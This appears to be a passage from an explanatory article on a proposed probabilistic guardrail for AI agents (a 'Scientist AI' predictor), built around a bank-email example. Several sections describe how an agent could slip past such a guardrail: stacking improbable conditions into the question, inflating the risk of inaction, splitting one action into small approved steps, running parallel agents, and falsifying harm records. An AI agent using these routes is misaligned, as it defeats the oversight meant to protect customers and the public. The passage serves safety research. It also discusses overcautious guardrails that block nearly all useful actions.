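where Z is a single number, the same for all theories, that the network also learns. Training penalises any difference between the two sides. In the bank example, the right-hand side is 0.540, 0.048 and 0.012 for the three theories. The condition holds for all of them when Z is 0.6 and the network builds them with probabilities 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, which are again the posteriors. The advantage is that each training step needs the score of only one theory, so nobody ever has to compute the sum over all of them.

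If the penalty is exactly zero for every theory, the network samples from the exact posterior. But training checks only the theories that the network tries. A network that never tries the rumour theory can satisfy the condition for the other two, with Z at 0.588, and the risk it reports will again be 0.0026. Bengio and colleagues compare the search to looking for all the world's mountains with poor eyesight and only an altimeter. Patterns in the terrain help, but only a visit to every spot would guarantee that no mountain is missing. Their partial remedy is to give the system every theory that scientists have already proposed, so that it does not miss a known one. For the bank, that would include economists' work on bank runs.

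In an early implementation, Deleu and colleagues (2022) trained a GFlowNet to sample causal models approximately according to their posterior weights. Researchers have since applied the same kind of training to language models, treating the chain of reasoning that leads to an answer as the hidden quantity to sample.

### A fast answer and a slow answer

In the 2026 design, the predictor can answer in two ways. The fast answer comes from a single pass through the network, like a person's first impression. Bengio and colleagues expect these answers to be inconsistent at times and unreliable in unfamiliar situations.

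The slow answer uses a small set of statements proposed by the Explainer. The predictor rates how likely each is to be true and how likely the answer would be in either case. The system then averages the results, and can repeat this with several different sets. For the bank's email, the Explainer might propose "a rumour spreads that the bank is in trouble". If the predictor gives this statement 0.02, and gives H a probability of 0.6 if it is true and 0.0026 if it is false, the slow answer is

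0.02 × 0.6 + 0.98 × 0.0026 ≈ 0.0145.

The Explainer's output resembles the chain of thought that current language models write before answering, except that each step is a statement with its own probability. Bengio and colleagues compare the steps to a proof sketch, which can make someone much more confident in a conjecture than a first impression would. The system can show the statements to a person, who could see that the risk comes almost entirely from the rumour.

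If the Explainer generates something irrelevant, such as "it rains on the day of the email", the predictor gives nearly the same probability whether or not it rains, so the slow answer is no better than the fast one.

By the rules of probability, the two answers should be equal, and the planned training penalises the predictor for inconsistencies between its probabilities. Potash tested whether existing language models are already consistent without such training. In one puzzle, three news sources disagree about whether a textile factory will close, and the model must judge from past reports how careful each source is. The model estimates the probability of closure directly. In separate conversations, it also estimates how likely one of the sources is to be careful, how likely closure would be if that source were careful, and how likely it would be if the source were careless. Combining these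 estimates gives the slow answer, which Potash compared with the direct one.

For the best models, the two answers differed little, by an average of 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5. Claude Haiku 5.5, a small, fast model, had the largest gap, about 4.5 times that of GPT-6.1 Sol when measured in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1−p). On this scale, a move from 1% to 2% is about as large as one from 33% to 50%. For Haiku, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro, a substantial part of the inconsistency remained when Potash reworded the questions, so asking again and averaging would not remove that part. More reasoning did not help either. The two most consistent models wrote 400 to 500 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning per answer, while DeepSeek wrote about 16,900.

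The slow answers were closer to the truth than the direct ones in 39% to 49% of cases, depending on the model. This is a concern for the Explainer, which is meant partly to improve accuracy, but the test differs from LawZero's plan in two ways. Potash chose the intermediate statements instead of letting a trained system propose them, and none of the models had received the training meant to make the two answers agree.

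In every model, the direct answer's error was 2.2 to 4.8 times as large when the two answers were far apart as when they nearly agreed. A scaffold could therefore ask for both answers and, without anyone knowing the true probability, refer the action to a person when they differ too much.

### Consistent, accurate and calibrated

A predictor can be perfectly consistent and still badly calibrated. If it gave the rumour theory a weight of 0.0002 instead of 0.02 and reasoned correctly from there, its fast and slow answers would agree, but both would be far too low.

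Potash's puzzles have known correct probabilities, so they also measure accuracy. The average error of the direct answers ranged from 0.34 in log-odds for GPT-6.1 Sol to 0.73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. An error of 0.73 would turn the bank's risk of 0.0145 into either 0.007 or 0.030, and the lower figure would let the email past a threshold of 0.01. Across the models, the errors averaged 0.09 when a puzzle stated every number and 0.69 when it used words such as "usually", as most evidence about a bank's customers does. The errors were larger with such words partly because a model cannot determine exactly which number the puzzle's author had in mind.

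These results may not carry over to a guardrail, because Potash kept only puzzles whose answers lie between 0.1 and 0.9, and a guardrail mostly has to distinguish between small probabilities, such as 0.003 and 0.015. The puzzles also contain all the relevant information, whereas a forecast about real customers depends on knowledge of how people behave.

Calibration at such small probabilities is hard to check even with real outcomes. If the bank sends 100 emails that each have a true 0.0145 probability of being followed by a run, there is a 23% chance that no run follows any of them. In that case, the outcomes would give testers little reason to doubt a predictor that had put the risk at 0.003 each time. Testers would need thousands of comparable forecasts, or would have to pool many kinds of rare event and hope that good calibration on some carries over to the rest.

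### Epistemic caution

The most dangerous mistake a guardrail can make is to assign a near-zero probability of harm to an action when the evidence does not justify it. Bengio and colleagues call the absence of such mistakes epistemic caution. The predictor should never assign a statement a probability near 1 unless the ideal posterior, the exact Bayesian answer given the prior and the data, is also near 1.

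The formal definition of epistemic caution uses a small number ρ, for example 0.01. An answer fails at level ρ if it is below ρ/2 while the ideal posterior is above ρ, or above 1 − ρ/2 while the ideal posterior is below 1 − ρ. The sampler that missed the rumour theory fails at ρ = 0.01, because it answered 0.0026, which is below 0.005, when the ideal posterior was 0.0145. A predictor is epistemically cautious if, for every choice of ρ, the proportion of such failures among the questions it receives in use shrinks to zero as training computation grows.

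Bengio and colleagues prove that their predictor has this property, but the proof is short because it assumes most of the result. It assumes that, as training continues, the predictor's answers converge to the ideal posterior on almost all questions asked in use. It follows that answers far from the posterior become rare. The ideal posterior is the training objective's only optimum, but this doesn't show that training will reach it.

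The result also gives no figure for the error of a predictor trained with finite computation. Bengio and colleagues leave measuring that error to future work, and they accept that a trained predictor may still be overconfident on rare questions, which an agent might find with enough attempts. A cautious predictor, like an honest one, can be confidently wrong if the data are misleading.

Even in the limit, the definition allows moderate underestimates. An answer of 0.008 to the bank's question does not fail at any ρ, because it is more than half of 0.0145, yet it would let the email past a threshold of 0.01. The scaffold therefore needs a safety margin. If the predictor's answers are usually within 0.005 of the ideal posterior, the scaffold should approve only actions with a predicted risk below 0.005, which usually keeps the ideal risk under 0.01. The 2025 paper suggests estimating this error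 with existing statistical methods and lowering the threshold when it is large. It calls the error computational uncertainty, because more computation reduces it even without new data.

### Questions with almost impossible premises

Some questions have no reliable answer however much computation the predictor uses. The probability of Y given X is a ratio,

P(Y | X) = P(X and Y) / P(X).

If X is impossible, the numerator and denominator are both zero, so the ratio is undefined and any answer satisfies the training objective. Bengio and colleagues treat this as a safety problem as well as a mathematical one. If training does not determine the answer, something else will, possibly including a hidden tendency in the network to favour certain outcomes.

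A premise that is merely very unlikely causes a milder form of the same problem. Suppose someone asks for the risk of a run if all customers receive the email and none of them mentions it to anyone. If this premise has a probability of one in a billion and the true risk given the premise is 0.1, the probability of the premise and a run together is one in 10 billion. An error of one in 10 billion in estimating that joint probability could change the answer to 0 or 0.2, though it would be too small to matter elsewhere. A network that estimates the ratio directly also has difficulty, because hardly anything in its training resembles the premise.

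An agent that can influence how the scaffold words the question could exploit this by adding conditions until the predictor returns a low number. The 2025 paper proposes that the guardrail reject any question whose premise is impossible or has a probability below a small threshold, especially if the action could do harm. The guardrail can also pass the question to a person.

Setting that limit is hard because almost any detailed description is improbable in advance. The exact wording of the bank's email may have had less than a one in a billion chance of being written, and a guardrail that rejected it for that reason would reject almost everything. Treating the act of sending the email as an intervention avoids part of the problem, because do(a) sets the action without dividing by its probability. But the agent's proposal and the other circumstances still enter as observations, so the limit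 would have to distinguish ordinary detail in them from conditions that contradict what the predictor has learned about the world. Bengio and colleagues do not say how to do this.

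## What counts as harm and when an action is blocked

Designers will also want to prevent harms that, unlike the one in the bank example, nobody can identify by checking a database. They have to choose the rule the scaffold applies to determine when a predicted risk is too high.

### Writing the harm event

Bengio and colleagues do not define harm in the 2026 paper. They see choosing H as a normative decision that people should make, and they let designers state it in ordinary language. In one of their examples, H occurs when the system has reduced people's ability to inspect, retrain or shut it down. In another, H occurs when a single actor has gained economic, computational or political resources beyond a set limit.

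They grant that a definition of harm with no loopholes would arguably solve the alignment problem, which is how to make AI systems do what people intend. They argue that the guardrail doesn't need a definition that strong, because the choice of definition, H, affects only the guardrail and the analysis of the system. But the agent still searches for proposals that pass, and a capable agent may find actions that cause damage H does not cover.

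Ordinary language is also ambiguous, so the predictor has to keep several readings in play. Suppose the bank writes H as "the email damages confidence in the bank". The predictor gives a weight of 90% to the reading that customers withdraw over 5% of deposits, which has a probability of 0.0145. It gives the other 10% to the reading that customers trust the bank less when asked in a survey, which has a probability of 0.30. The averaged risk is

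0.9 × 0.0145 + 0.1 × 0.30 ≈ 0.043,

about three times the answer for withdrawals alone.

In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues described a stricter version, in which the predictor estimates the probability that an action violates at least one plausible reading of the rule. For the email, this probability is at least 30%, so a 5% threshold would block it, whereas the email would pass if judged by its averaged risk of 4.3%. The strict version is safer if the bank meant the less likely reading. But considering more readings can raise the probability and never lower it, so a vague rule could block nearly every action.

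Precise wording avoids this but leaves gaps. "Over 5% of deposits within a week" does not cover a 4.9% loss or a slow outflow over two months. It also counts a 6% loss and a 60% loss as the same event. The bank could define several harm events, each with its own threshold, and accept less risk of the worse ones.

Some ambiguities remain however much data the predictor has. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) compares a theory in which H means that harm has occurred with one in which H means that the records show harm. As long as the records are accurate, both theories predict the same data. If an agent could edit the deposit figures, the theories' predictions would differ, and the false records would count as evidence for the wrong theory. The suggested remedy is to treat tampering with the records as a harm, so that the guardrail can block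 the first attempt.

### Harm compared with what?

The statement "H happened" leaves out what would have happened otherwise. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, build that comparison into the definition. They measure the harm of an action against a default action, such as giving a patient no treatment:

harm = average of max(0, U(default) − U(action)),

where U is how well off the person ends up. The average runs over what might be true of this person, and cases where the action leaves the person better off count as zero.

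They illustrate this with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom die. Another cures 80% and kills 20%. Under both treatments, 20% of patients die, so a predictor of the probability of death would return 0.2 for each. The first treatment has a counterfactual harm of zero, while the second has 0.1, because half of the patients it kills would have lived without it.

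*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) compares the outcome with a default level of well-being instead of a default action. An action harms someone if it leaves them below that level and, compared with some alternative action, causes that outcome rather than a better one. The paper calls the harm strict if the alternative also would not have left the person even worse off.

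In the main example, doing nothing would also cause injuries. A self-driving car detects a stationary car ahead and will hit it within 8 seconds. The manufacturer assumes that the driver, Bob, needs 10 seconds to take over, so the car steers into the safety fence and injures him. If it had carried on, both drivers would have suffered much worse injuries. Bob's well-being is 1 if he is unhurt, 0.5 if the car hits the fence and 0 if it hits the other car.

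| Definition | Comparison | Verdict on hitting the fence |
|---|---|---|
| H is "Bob is injured" | None | H happens |
| Richens and colleagues | Carrying on | No harm, and a benefit of 0.5 |
| Beckers and colleagues | Bob unhurt | Harm, but not strict harm |
| Beckers and colleagues, with "alert Bob" as a third option | Bob unhurt | Strict harm, if Bob could have steered clear |

A guardrail that used the event "Bob is injured" with an absolute threshold would block the turn into the fence. If its fallback was to do nothing, the car would hit the other car. Defining H as "Bob is severely injured" avoids this, because the turn makes that event much less likely. Careful wording can therefore achieve much of what a baseline would, but only if the designers anticipated the case.

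Beckers and colleagues object that Richens and colleagues' definition, which uses a default action as the baseline, implies that anyone who takes the default does no harm. Under that definition, a doctor who follows the guidelines and triggers a rare, severe allergic reaction would not have harmed the patient. Richens and colleagues reply that Beckers and colleagues' own definition attributes harm to some harmless actions and is too hard to compute except in simple causal models. Beckers and colleagues accept that computing it is hard in general, but they expect the models in real cases to be small. The world model of a Scientist AI would be enormous, so this difficulty matters more for a guardrail than for a court examining one accident.

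A guardrail can use any of these definitions. The 2024 paper by Bengio and colleagues requires only that H either happens or does not, so H could be "a customer ends up worse off than if the bank had sent nothing". But nobody can observe how the same customer would have fared without the email, so testers cannot compare forecasts of this H with outcomes directly. They can check forecasts of the plain event against next week's deposits. Since calibration at small probabilities is already hard to test, this difference is a strong reason to keep H plain and put the comparison with a baseline into the blocking rule.

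### Two blocking rules

So far the bank has used an absolute rule, which considers only the risk if the agent goes ahead. The 2026 paper instead uses a relative rule for the predictor's own answers. It compares the log-odds of H if the scaffold releases an answer with the log-odds if it withholds the answer:

rise = log-odds of H if released − log-odds of H if withheld.

The scaffold withholds the answer if the rise is at or above a threshold α. A negative rise counts as zero. An agent's action is compared with a default action.

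Suppose the risk of a bank run is 0.002 if the bank says nothing and 0.0145 if it sends the email. Sending the email raises the odds from 0.002/0.998 ≈ 0.0020 to 0.0145/0.9855 ≈ 0.0147, a factor of about 7.3, so the log-odds rise by ln 7.3 ≈ 1.99. An absolute threshold of 5% lets the email through, but a log-odds threshold of 1, which allows the odds to rise by a factor of about 2.7, blocks it. A reworded email would pass the log-odds threshold only if it brought the risk below about 0.54%.

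The rules can also disagree in the other direction, as in these invented cases:

| Action | Risk without it | Risk with it | Rise in log-odds | Absolute threshold of 5% | Log-odds threshold of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The maintenance email | 0.002 | 0.0145 | 1.99 | Passes | Blocked |
| The same email during a panic | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.44 | Blocked | Passes |
| A reassuring email during a panic | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0 | Blocked | Passes |
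| A change of font on the website | 0.0000001 | 0.000001 | 2.30 | Passes | Blocked |

The absolute rule fails worst on the reassuring email, because it counts risk that the agent did not create. Richens and colleagues describe a similar fault in an AI assistant that manages Alice's investment. The assistant can scale the investment up or down, cancel it, or make a trade that adds a guaranteed $10. If it is programmed to avoid variation in her returns, it never chooses the trade, however strong the aversion is. If the aversion is strong enough, it cancels the investment, because it treats the market's ups and downs as effects of its own actions.

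The relative rule is too lenient on the second email, which adds ten percentage points to the risk of a run, and too strict on the change of font. To keep the log-odds finite, Bengio and colleagues (2026) replace any probability below a small number ε with ε, which partly fixes the problem with the font. If ε is 0.001, both of the font's probabilities become 0.001 and the rise is zero. For the second email, the bank could add an absolute limit that applies only to actions that increase the risk.

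The relative rule also needs accurate forecasts for both the action and inaction. If the predictor estimated the risk of silence at 0.006 when it was really 0.002, the rise would be only 0.89 and the maintenance email would pass. An agent could therefore get an action approved by making inaction look more dangerous than it is, without hiding anything about the action.

Comparing overall probabilities can also hide harm. The email might prevent a run in some cases and start one in others, but the rule measures only the net effect. Little harm is hidden here because silence leads to a run in only 0.2% of cases, so the email must start a run that silence would have avoided in between 1.25% and 1.45% of cases. Much more can be hidden when the default is dangerous. The two treatments both lower the death rate from 50% to 20%, so the rise is zero for both, even though one of them kills patients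 who would have lived without it.

### Choosing the default

The 2026 rule assumes that withholding an answer is the conservative choice. Bengio and colleagues say that cases where withholding is itself risky need a separate analysis, and that a guardrail for an agent needs a conservative default action or policy. In their 2025 paper, they suggested handing the task to a simpler AI that stays within narrow limits, or referring it to a person. The bank could postpone the maintenance while somebody reads the email. A car 8 seconds from a collision can't wait for a person to review the situation, so its designers have to choose a default in advance.

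The relative rule also depends on the default, because it compares an action's risk with the default's. If the bank's default were to shut every cash machine without explanation, at a risk of 0.01, the maintenance email would raise the log-odds by only 0.38 and would pass, even though its own risk would be unchanged.

### Many small risks

A guardrail that checks each action separately can approve every step of a course that is very likely to end in harm. If each action has a risk p, given that no harm has happened yet, the chance of harm over n actions is

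1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If an agent takes 25 actions, each with an independent 10% chance of causing harm, the chance of at least one harm is about 93%. For 1,000 actions at 0.1% each, which a busy agent could take in a day, it is about 63%. Bengio and colleagues saw this effect in their 2024 paper, in a simulated game of up to 25 moves. Even a guardrail given the true risk of every move often failed to prevent harm when its threshold was 10%.

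The relative rule has the same weakness if each new action is compared with the situation the previous ones created. The bank's agent could put a notice on the website, then text business customers, then email everyone. If these steps raise the risk from 0.2% to 0.39%, then to 0.75% and finally to 1.45%, each raises the log-odds by about 0.66, so a threshold of 1 would allow all three. Together they raise the log-odds by 1.99, as much as the email that the scaffold blocked.

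The 2026 paper therefore has a second threshold for a whole deployment. It limits how much higher the log-odds of H may be under the guarded system than under a system that always withholds its answers. By this measure, the bank's three messages together would exceed a limit of 1. In one of the paper's examples, a mental-health chatbot makes users more vulnerable over many conversations, though each reply looks acceptable by itself.

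Bengio and colleagues' safety argument also requires that meeting the per-action threshold keeps the whole sequence of actions within its limit. They state this condition without proving it, so someone has to check or assume it for each harm event and each deployment. The condition is necessary even if the predictor returns the exact Bayesian posterior, because individually acceptable actions could still add up to a large effect.

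The condition can fail when actions are checked separately. Suppose two agents at the bank prepare an email and a text message at the same time, and either message alone would raise the risk of a run to 0.6. The scaffold checks the email on the assumption that the text will go out, so the risk is 0.6 with or without the email, and the rise is zero. The check on the text gives the same result, so both messages go out. Together they raise the log-odds of a run by about 6.6 compared with sending neither.

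Beckers and colleagues discuss a similar problem in judging past events. In one example, a military drone bombs a refugee camp that rebels were about to attack. The refugees would have died anyway, yet most people would say the drone harmed them. An absolute threshold would have caught the bank's two messages, which is another reason to use both rules. The 2026 paper leaves for future work the question of whether the safety properties hold when several predictors interact.

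A risk budget is one way to connect the two thresholds. If the number of actions is limited and the designers can show how individual risks combine, they can divide the acceptable total among the actions. To keep the total risk within 5% over 1,000 actions, the bank could allow each action a risk of 0.005%. This works even if the risks are related, because the probability of at least one harm never exceeds the sum of the separate probabilities. But such a limit would block many useful actions, and no predictor has been shown to distinguish a risk of 0.005% from one of 0.05%.

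Alternatively, the scaffold could keep a running total of the risk. The maintenance email adds 0.0125 to the risk of a run, so four such emails would reach a limit of 5%. After that, the scaffold would block any action that adds risk or refer it to a person. A monthly reset would let work continue but also let slow harms build up from one month to the next. Bengio and colleagues leave the choice between resets, running totals and changing thresholds to future work.

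A running total of predicted risk cannot correct for the predictor's errors. If the predictor reported zero risk for 1,000 actions that each had a true risk of 0.1%, the total would stay at zero while the chance of at least one harm reached about 63%.

### False alarms

Lower thresholds stop more harm but also block more harmless actions. Since most of an agent's actions are harmless, even a small error rate produces many false alarms. Suppose the bank's agents propose 100,000 actions a year, of which 10 would cause serious harm. A guardrail that catches 9 of the 10 and wrongly blocks 1% of the others would block about 1,009 actions, fewer than 1% of them harmful. Staff who review so many false alarms might start approving everything.

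For half of the blocks to be correct, the guardrail could wrongly block only about 1 in 11,000 harmless actions. A second, slower check would help. If it cleared 99% of the false alarms and confirmed 90% of the correct blocks, about 18 blocks would remain, 8 of them correct. This assumes that the two checks make different mistakes, which is doubtful if both rely on the same predictor.

A block is not necessarily a mistake just because the action would have been harmless. With a threshold of 1%, a perfect predictor would block the maintenance email because its risk is 1.45%, even though over 98% of such emails would not lead to a run. Counting blocked actions that would have been harmless therefore partly measures how cautious the guardrail's designers chose to be.

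Too much caution can also make a guardrail useless. In the 2024 simulation, some guardrails judged each move by the most alarming of several plausible theories instead of the average. The most cautious of them rejected almost every move, so there was little harm, but the player also earned little. Bengio and colleagues list overcaution as an open problem and suggest that a mentor's demonstrations of harmless behaviour might help.

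### Who should set the threshold

One way to set a threshold is to compare costs. Suppose a run would cost the bank 100 million dollars, and sending the email would save it 1 million compared with silence. The bank should send the email only if doing so raises the risk of a run by less than 1 percentage point. The email raises it by 1.25 points, so the bank should not send it. A run would also hurt customers and other banks. If they lost another 400 million, the threshold should be 0.2 points. A bank that counts only its own losses will therefore tolerate too much risk, which supports Bengio's view that society should decide how much is acceptable.

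Harms such as a loss of human control over AI are hard to quantify in this way, and people will disagree about the estimates. Bengio and colleagues call the whole-course limit a normative choice and do not try to settle it. They point out that a stricter limit can also weaken the guarantee that training will avoid dangerous predictors, because more of the predictors that training could produce then count as dangerous.

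The choice of default needs the same scrutiny as the threshold. In the self-driving car example, the manufacturer says hitting the fence was justified because carrying on would have been worse. Bob says an alert would have given him time to avoid both. Beckers and colleagues trace the dispute to the manufacturer's list of options, which left out alerting Bob because of the manufacturer's own 10-second standard. The same could happen at the bank if the people who want the email sent also choose the default that the guardrail compares it with.

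## Bounding the risk when the right theory is unknown

The bank's figure of 0.0145 is an average over three theories that cannot all be right. If the rumour theory is right, the risk of a run is 0.6, about 40 times the average. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, which Bengio and colleagues posted in August 2024 and later revised, looks for a more cautious estimate. The scaffold should be able to compute this estimate without knowing which theory is right, and the estimate should rarely be lower than the risk under the right theory. The "oracle" in the title is an idealised predictor that computes posteriors exactly.

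### A committee with one right member

The paper starts with a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the data equally well. One member has the correct theory, but nobody knows which one. Suppose a committee of 100 judges the bank's email. Ninety-nine members put the risk of a run at 0.001, and one puts it at 0.6. The average is about 0.007, so the email passes even a threshold of 0.01. If that one member is right, the committee has approved an email that will probably cause a run.

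The committee could use its highest estimate instead of the average. That number can't be lower than the true risk, because one of the hundred estimates comes from the member who is right. But a real committee might include a member who predicts disaster from every action, and that member's estimates would block everything. Bengio and colleagues therefore use each theory's posterior probability to decide how much weight to give its risk estimate.

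If the posteriors are sound, a bank that wants the lowest expected losses should use the average, because the rumour theory will be right in about 2% of the cases where it has a posterior of 2%. The highest estimate suits designers who suspect that their prior gave the right theory too little weight, or who want protection even in the 2% of cases where the rumour theory is right.

### When the data are independent

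The problem is easier when every observation is an independent draw from one unchanging distribution. The posterior probability of the true theory then approaches 1 as data accumulate. This requires that the true theory has a prior above zero, that the theories can be put in a numbered list (possibly infinite), and that no two theories predict exactly the same data.

Convergence can be slow when theories differ mainly about rare events. Suppose 2 in 1,000 notices cause a run, but a rival theory puts the rate at 1 in 1,000. The bank would need about 12,000 notices, on average, to shift the odds by a factor of 100 toward the correct theory.

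For independent data, the paper's rule is to multiply each theory's posterior by its probability of harm, pick the theory with the largest product, and use that theory's probability of harm as the risk. For the bank's email, the products are 0.0009, 0.0016 and 0.0120. The rumour theory has the largest product, so the guardrail reports that theory's probability of harm, 0.6, as the risk.

Bengio and colleagues prove that, after some finite number of observations, this figure is never below the true risk. The proof is short. Let p* and h* be the posterior and the probability of harm under the true theory, and p and h those under the theory the rule picks. The rule picks the largest product, so p × h ≥ p* × h*. With enough data, the true theory has the highest posterior, so p* ≥ p. Together these give

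p* × h ≥ p × h ≥ p* × h*,

and dividing by p* leaves h ≥ h*.

The result does not establish how much data is enough, and the rule can fail with less. If the rumour theory's posterior had been 0.002 instead of 0.02, its product would have been 0.0012. The rule would then have picked the theory that some customers worry, and given a risk of 0.02 even if the rumour theory was true.

An agent's data are rarely independent anyway, because each notice affects how customers read the next one and the agent chooses its actions based on earlier results.

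### When the data are dependent

With dependent data, the true theory's posterior may never approach 1, but it probably won't fall very far. Let δ be the chance of failure that the designers accept. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's posterior never falls below δ times its prior.

Bengio and colleagues explain this by imagining a stock whose price is 1 divided by the true theory's posterior. They show that this price does not rise on average, so nobody can expect to profit from trading the stock. If it had more than a 10% chance of ever rising tenfold, an investor could buy it, sell it if it rose tenfold, and make money on average. The chance that the posterior ever drops to a tenth of the prior is therefore at most 10%.

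The bank's numbers fit this limit. The quiet record cut the rumour theory's weight fivefold, from 0.1 to 0.02. If the rumour theory is true, the probability of a drop that large is at most 20%, and the probability of the quiet record was 12%.

A weak bound on the risk follows directly. With probability at least 1 − δ, at all times and for every action,

true risk ≤ largest value of (posterior × probability of harm) / (δ × prior of the true theory).

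If the rumour theory is true and δ is 0.1, the right-hand side is 0.012 / (0.1 × 0.1) = 1.2. A bound of 1.2 is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1.

The paper's stronger bound uses a cautious set of theories, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, introduced for an AI that imitates a person. To build the set, rank the theories from most to least probable and choose a number α between 0 and 1. A theory belongs to the set if

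its posterior ≥ α × (its posterior + the posteriors of all likelier theories).

The scaffold then uses the highest probability that any theory in the set assigns to harm. If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ, this number is never below the true risk. This is because the true theory's posterior probably stays above α, which keeps the theory in the set. Any theory with a posterior above α is in the set because the sum in brackets cannot exceed 1.

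For the bank, the theory that customers ignore the email is always in the set. The theory that some customers worry is in the set if α is at most 0.08/0.98 ≈ 0.082, and the rumour theory if α is at most 0.02. The last three columns of the table show the guaranteed probability that the bound holds under each theory, if that theory is true. This probability is 1 − α/prior, where the prior is that of the true theory.

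| α | Theories in the set | Bound | If customers ignore it | If some worry | If rumours spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Ignore | 0.001 | 67% | 33% | No guarantee |
| 0.05 | Ignore, worry | 0.02 | 92% | 83% | 50% |
| 0.009 | All three | 0.6 | 98.5% | 97% | 91% |

To be 90% sure of a valid bound if the rumour theory is true, the bank needs α below 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. With α at 0.009, the bound is 60%, and the bank would block the email under any sensible threshold. With α at 0.05, the bound is 2%, so a bank with a 5% threshold would send the email.

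These percentages describe the method before the data come in. They do not mean the bank can be 91% sure of the bound after seeing its own quiet record. They cover all times and all actions together, so an agent cannot weaken the guarantee by trying hundreds of wordings. The guarantee depends only on whether the true theory is in the set. This is an advantage over a guarantee for each separate forecast, but it requires exact calculations.

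### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested these rules on a simulated bandit, a standard problem named after slot machines, in which a player repeatedly chooses which of ten arms to pull. Each arm has ten features, randomly switched on or off. The player can see which features are on but doesn't know which ones count toward the reward. An arm's average reward is the number of its switched-on features that count, and each pull adds random noise.

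If a single reward exceeds a limit, the bandit explodes and the episode ends. The limit is roughly the average reward of the best arm in a typical episode, so the arms with the highest rewards are also the most dangerous. The paper compares this to a conflict between profit and safety. An episode lasts at most 25 steps and also ends if the guardrail rejects every arm.

There are 1,024 theories, one for each combination of paying features, and all start with equal weight. The player updates these weights after every pull and favours arms with a higher expected reward. Over 10,000 episodes, Bengio and colleagues compared four kinds of guardrail at several thresholds:

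| Guardrail | Risk compared with the threshold | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| True theory | The true risk | Almost no deaths at low thresholds, many at 10% |
| Average | The average over all theories | No deaths at low thresholds, frequent deaths at higher ones |
| Rule for independent data | The risk under the theory with the largest product | About as cautious as a cautious set with a low α |
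| Cautious set, α near 1 | The highest risk in a small set | Few rejections and frequent deaths |
| Cautious set, α near 0 | The highest risk in a large set | Almost every move rejected, few deaths and little reward |

The guardrail with the true theory has information that no real system would have, but it still fails at a threshold of 10% because small risks add up. Raising α let the player take more risks and earn more reward, but at a threshold of 10% and a high α, explosions ended so many episodes early that the reward started to fall again.

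At intermediate values of α, the cautious set did about as well as the average. Sometimes it had more deaths and less reward, and sometimes the opposite. The experiment therefore gives little reason to prefer the cautious set, even though only the cautious set comes with a theorem.

The guarantee also applies only at values of α where the guardrail is least useful. Each theory has a prior of about 0.001, so 90% confidence requires α below about 0.0001. At the first move, the set then contains all 1,024 theories. For every arm, this includes a theory in which all of that arm's active features add to the reward, and many arms look dangerous under such a theory. If the guardrail rejects every arm, the episode ends before the player has learned anything, which probably explains much of the lost reward.

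In another test, the researchers compared the bound with the true risk while the player chose arms at random, with no rejections or deaths. For larger values of α, the bound held far more often than the theorem guarantees. But when an arm's true risk was 50%, the bound was usually too low if α was large. The bound held so often overall mostly because it overestimated the risk of safer arms, which doesn't help prevent explosions.

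The simulation is also close to a best case for the method, because the true theory is always on the list, the list is short, and a computer can calculate every posterior exactly.

### When someone falsifies the record of harm

The bandit's explosions can't be hidden, but the bank learns about withdrawals from a database that an agent might be able to edit. The correct theory is again that H means a bank run has happened, and the rival theory is that H means the database shows one.

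Accurate records never change the ratio between the weights of these two theories, however many we collect. Suppose each theory has a weight of 0.5, and the agent causes a run and then edits the deposit figures to hide it. The correct theory gave a record without a run a probability of, say, 1 in 1,000, while the other gave it a probability of 1. The correct theory's weight falls to about 0.001. With α at 0.009, it drops out of the cautious set, and the guardrail treats editing the database as a good way to prevent runs.

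The proposed remedy is to count tampering as a harm. This can block the first attempt if the correct theory is still in the cautious set and the predictor recognises the attempt as tampering. As α approaches 0, the probability approaches 1 that both theories stay in the set for as long as the records are accurate. If a single edit gets through, the false records start to push the correct theory out of the set.

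### If no theory is right

All these bounds assume that one of the theories is exactly true. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* gives an example of what can go wrong when none is. Suppose a coin is fair, but the only theories considered are that it lands heads 60% of the time and that it lands tails 60% of the time. The posterior probability of each theory will keep swinging between nearly 0 and nearly 1 forever.

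With independent data, the posterior at least concentrates on the theories whose predictions are closest to the truth overall. That does little to make a guardrail reliable, because the theory that best fits a thousand ordinary weeks at the bank can still be badly wrong about panics. The 2026 theorem about training does not solve this problem, because Bengio and colleagues measure safety there relative to the posterior, not the true world.

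*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* mainly criticizes this assumption. The note is unsigned, and LessWrong's automated filter rejected it under the forum's ban on AI-written posts, but its argument deserves an answer regardless of authorship. The note argues that the bound guarantees nothing if the true theory is missing. Checking that the theory is present would require verifying that the system's world model is adequate, which is the problem the bound was supposed to solve.

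If the true theory is not among the candidates, the theorem no longer applies, but the bound may still be at least as high as the true risk. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) states a similar condition for a machine that is learning to control a system without entering unsafe states. Even if the true model is outside the candidate set, the machine stays safe as long as the worst case in the set is at least as bad as reality. If the bank's customers behaved in a way that none of the three theories describes, and the true risk was 0.4, a set containing the rumour theory would still give a bound of 0.6. The guardrail needs a sufficiently pessimistic theory, which is easier to supply than a true one, though nobody can prove in general that the set contains one.

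The charge of circularity is weaker if the list of theories is extremely broad. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, suggest including, roughly, every world model that a computer program could describe. They consider this list large enough that assuming it contains the right theory is innocuous. The designers would then only have to assume that the world is computable, not check a theory of bank customers.

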